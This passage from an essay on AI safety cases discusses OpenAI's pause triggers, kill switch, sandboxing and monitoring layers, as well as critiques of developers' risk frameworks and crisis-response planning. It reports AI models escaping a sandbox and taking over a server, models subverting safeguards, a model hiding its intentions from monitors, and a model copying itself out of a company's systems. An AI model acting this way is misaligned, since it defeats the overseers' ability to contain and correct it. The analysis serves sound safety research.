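OpenAI also wants a plan to pause every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case. This is another trigger that comes before harm. After the takeover of an internal server on 5 July, the tests were off for two days. Under such a plan, they might have stayed off until staff had a new argument for containment.

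Another rule, the automatic pause, applies only when nobody acknowledges a priority alert within the time allowed, so it wouldn't have stopped the test that staff chose to continue on 27 June.

The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. OpenAI addressed some of the later stages in November, when it described four layers of protection: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. A model needs a safety review to move from research to use by staff, and another before release to the public.

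During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. Models train without access to the live internet, and OpenAI tests the sandbox by having teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out. Under the procedure, this is an argument from permission with the right kind of evidence. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after the September escape, with the models cut off from the internet.

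Once staff begin to use a model, it can reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal systems. OpenAI says it relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring at this stage. Irreversible losses also become easier to cause, because an agent that can read private messages and use the internet can send those messages to strangers. Safety arguments for this stage therefore need the most detail about which actions a safeguard blocks beforehand and which a monitor only reports.

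OpenAI already requires an approved safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The company's stop system cuts off the model's output, but CIOL points out that the job's process may keep running. If an agent has already started a program that deletes files, stopping the agent may not stop the program. A safety case that relies on the stop system has to account for anything the agent has already started.

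Outsiders will check part of this. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models and safeguards. Six people from one of them, Apollo Research, will work inside the company for four months. Their questions include whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo is allowed to publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says they get less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised. He isn't sure that OpenAI's September plan would be enough either, but thinks it would be far ahead of current practice if the company carried it out in full.

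David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he left, is more critical. He thinks the habit of fixing problems as they appear will fail with autonomous agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He wants AI companies to have the redundancy of nuclear plants and busy airports, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI's four layers are a step towards that, provided they don't share a weakness. A model that hides its intentions well might get past both the alignment tests and the monitors, leaving two layers.

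### What if nobody can list the losses?

The customer-records agent has a known set of tools, but a general-purpose assistant answers millions of people, who can use the answers for anything. A list of what the assistant can affect would therefore include most of human life. The developer can still name the losses it fears, such as mass deaths, but can't trace each one to a permission it could remove, because the user takes the action.

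Clymer and colleagues deal with this by narrowing the argument to one route, in which novices get help with one kind of attack. But they also need the claim that the assistant can't raise the risk above the limit in any other way, and the only evidence they list for it is experts' assessment of tests of its capabilities. A hazard that nobody listed could still make that claim false. They acknowledge a similar difficulty with their test requests, which are hard to make representative when there are many routes to harm. They suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or similar to innocent ones, in the hope that a user who can't get help with those can't get help with the others.

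A developer can also reduce the number of losses it has to consider. It can offer the assistant's riskiest abilities only to people it has vetted, or release a version that gives advice but can't act. Otherwise it should say that its safety case covers only some routes to harm. That is less reassuring, but a regulator could then, for example, ask another team to look for the others.

### How much confidence do these arguments deserve?

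Collman and colleagues think developers claim far too much. They reviewed five companies' frameworks, published between December 2023 and March 2025, and found that none set out a way to estimate the total risk, including risk from unforeseen dangers. The companies instead "rely on someone involved noting a concrete problem before it's too late". OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the versions in the review, but OpenAI's 2025 framework still asks for safeguards against known routes to harm.

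They want each developer to estimate the chance that it will fail to anticipate a danger, fail to detect it or fail to provide an adequate safeguard, and to state the remaining risk. For example, if a developer has a 95% chance of anticipating a danger, a 90% chance of detecting it when it arises and an 80% chance of responding well, it has only a 68% chance of doing all three.

The first of those figures is the hardest to defend. A developer that gives a precise probability for dangers it hasn't imagined may create the same false confidence that Collman and colleagues criticise. They reply that a guess is better than silence, because others can challenge it and the developer can update it. This is fair if the guess comes with a reason. They describe how the petroleum industry separates risks that a company has formally documented from those it hasn't, and investigates accidents and near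 misses to move risks into the first group. An AI developer could count how many of its own incidents involved a hazard missing from its list. If eight of the last 20 did, the developer could not sensibly claim that the list is 95% complete.

They also warn that a defence covering 99% of the possible attacks may succeed only 1% of the time. This is a fair warning about attackers, who can look for the gaps, but not about accidents. The same is true of the weakest path into a nuclear site.

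In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) raise a different objection. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from older industries without much of what made it useful. In those industries, engineers begin the safety case early in development, revise it until the system is retired, and let it influence the design. AI developers tend to build the model first and then argue that it is safe to release because they couldn't find a problem. The paper argues that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the safety case.

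Feakins and colleagues also think this weakens the usual argument for AI safety cases. Advocates point to the use of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power, but that record is relevant only if AI safety cases follow the same method. Otherwise, a safety case may become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision the company has already made.

Much of this criticism seems right. Starting from a list of losses partly answers it, because the company uses the list to decide which permissions the agent gets, how long the bank holds payments and where the backups go. One way to check whether a safety case is only paperwork is to ask what the company changed because of it. OpenAI's proposal moves the argument earlier, into training, but the guidelines stop at reinforcement learning. Feakins and colleagues object to splitting a system's life into separate safety cases, because a decision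 at one stage can create a hazard at another.

The comparison with engines is limited because an engineer can usually explain why a thicker blade is stronger, but nobody can yet predict in the same detail how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. AI developers will therefore have to rely more on tests than engine makers do, at least for claims about the model itself. They can follow engine makers' practice much more closely for permissions, delays and backups, which are ordinary engineering.

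### When prevention fails anyway

If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will get through. Mengesha therefore argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies and governments have neglected what happens after a safeguard fails. Developers' policies say when each company will tighten its own safeguards, but not how it will work with cloud providers, hospitals or other developers in a crisis. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but fails to improve itself, which leaves everyone unsure how serious the situation is.

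The Hugging Face attack showed a small version of this gap, since the two companies at first investigated it separately.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. A government body would publish scenarios, and each company or agency would file a plan stating what would trigger its response, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps, such as two organisations each expecting the other to act first. Companies that filed good plans might get easier access to public computing power, and those that failed to act on their own triggers could forfeit a bond. Companies may resist, because a public commitment limits their freedom to change their plans. Even an unenforced plan could help, because others would know what to expect.

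Clymer and colleagues' formula shows how this kind of preparation can count in a safety argument. Safeguards on a model reduce an attacker's chance of success, while preparation by the rest of society can reduce $D$, the damage from a successful attack. If better hospitals and faster vaccines cut a release's expected deaths from 100,000 to 20,000, they cut the risk by four fifths with no change to the model's safeguards. Clymer and colleagues attribute the broader case for such measures to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi, Mukobi and others, and give the example of using AI to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure.

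A developer should be careful about taking credit for this. It doesn't run the hospitals, so it needs evidence that they can cope, and it can't assume that they will have the money to do so next year. Preparation also saves only some of those who would otherwise die, and the remaining deaths are still irreversible. Nobody has shown how a response could reduce the damage from a permanent loss of human control, because the people who would carry it out might no longer be able to. Mengesha accepts that prevention still comes first for existential risks.

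The company with the customer-records agent has a smaller version of the same duty. Its safety case allows up to ten leaked files a year, so it should expect some leaks and decide now who will phone the patient, what help the company will offer and how soon. These plans don't belong in the argument that the agent is safe enough to run, because those ten files already count as lost under the harm limit.
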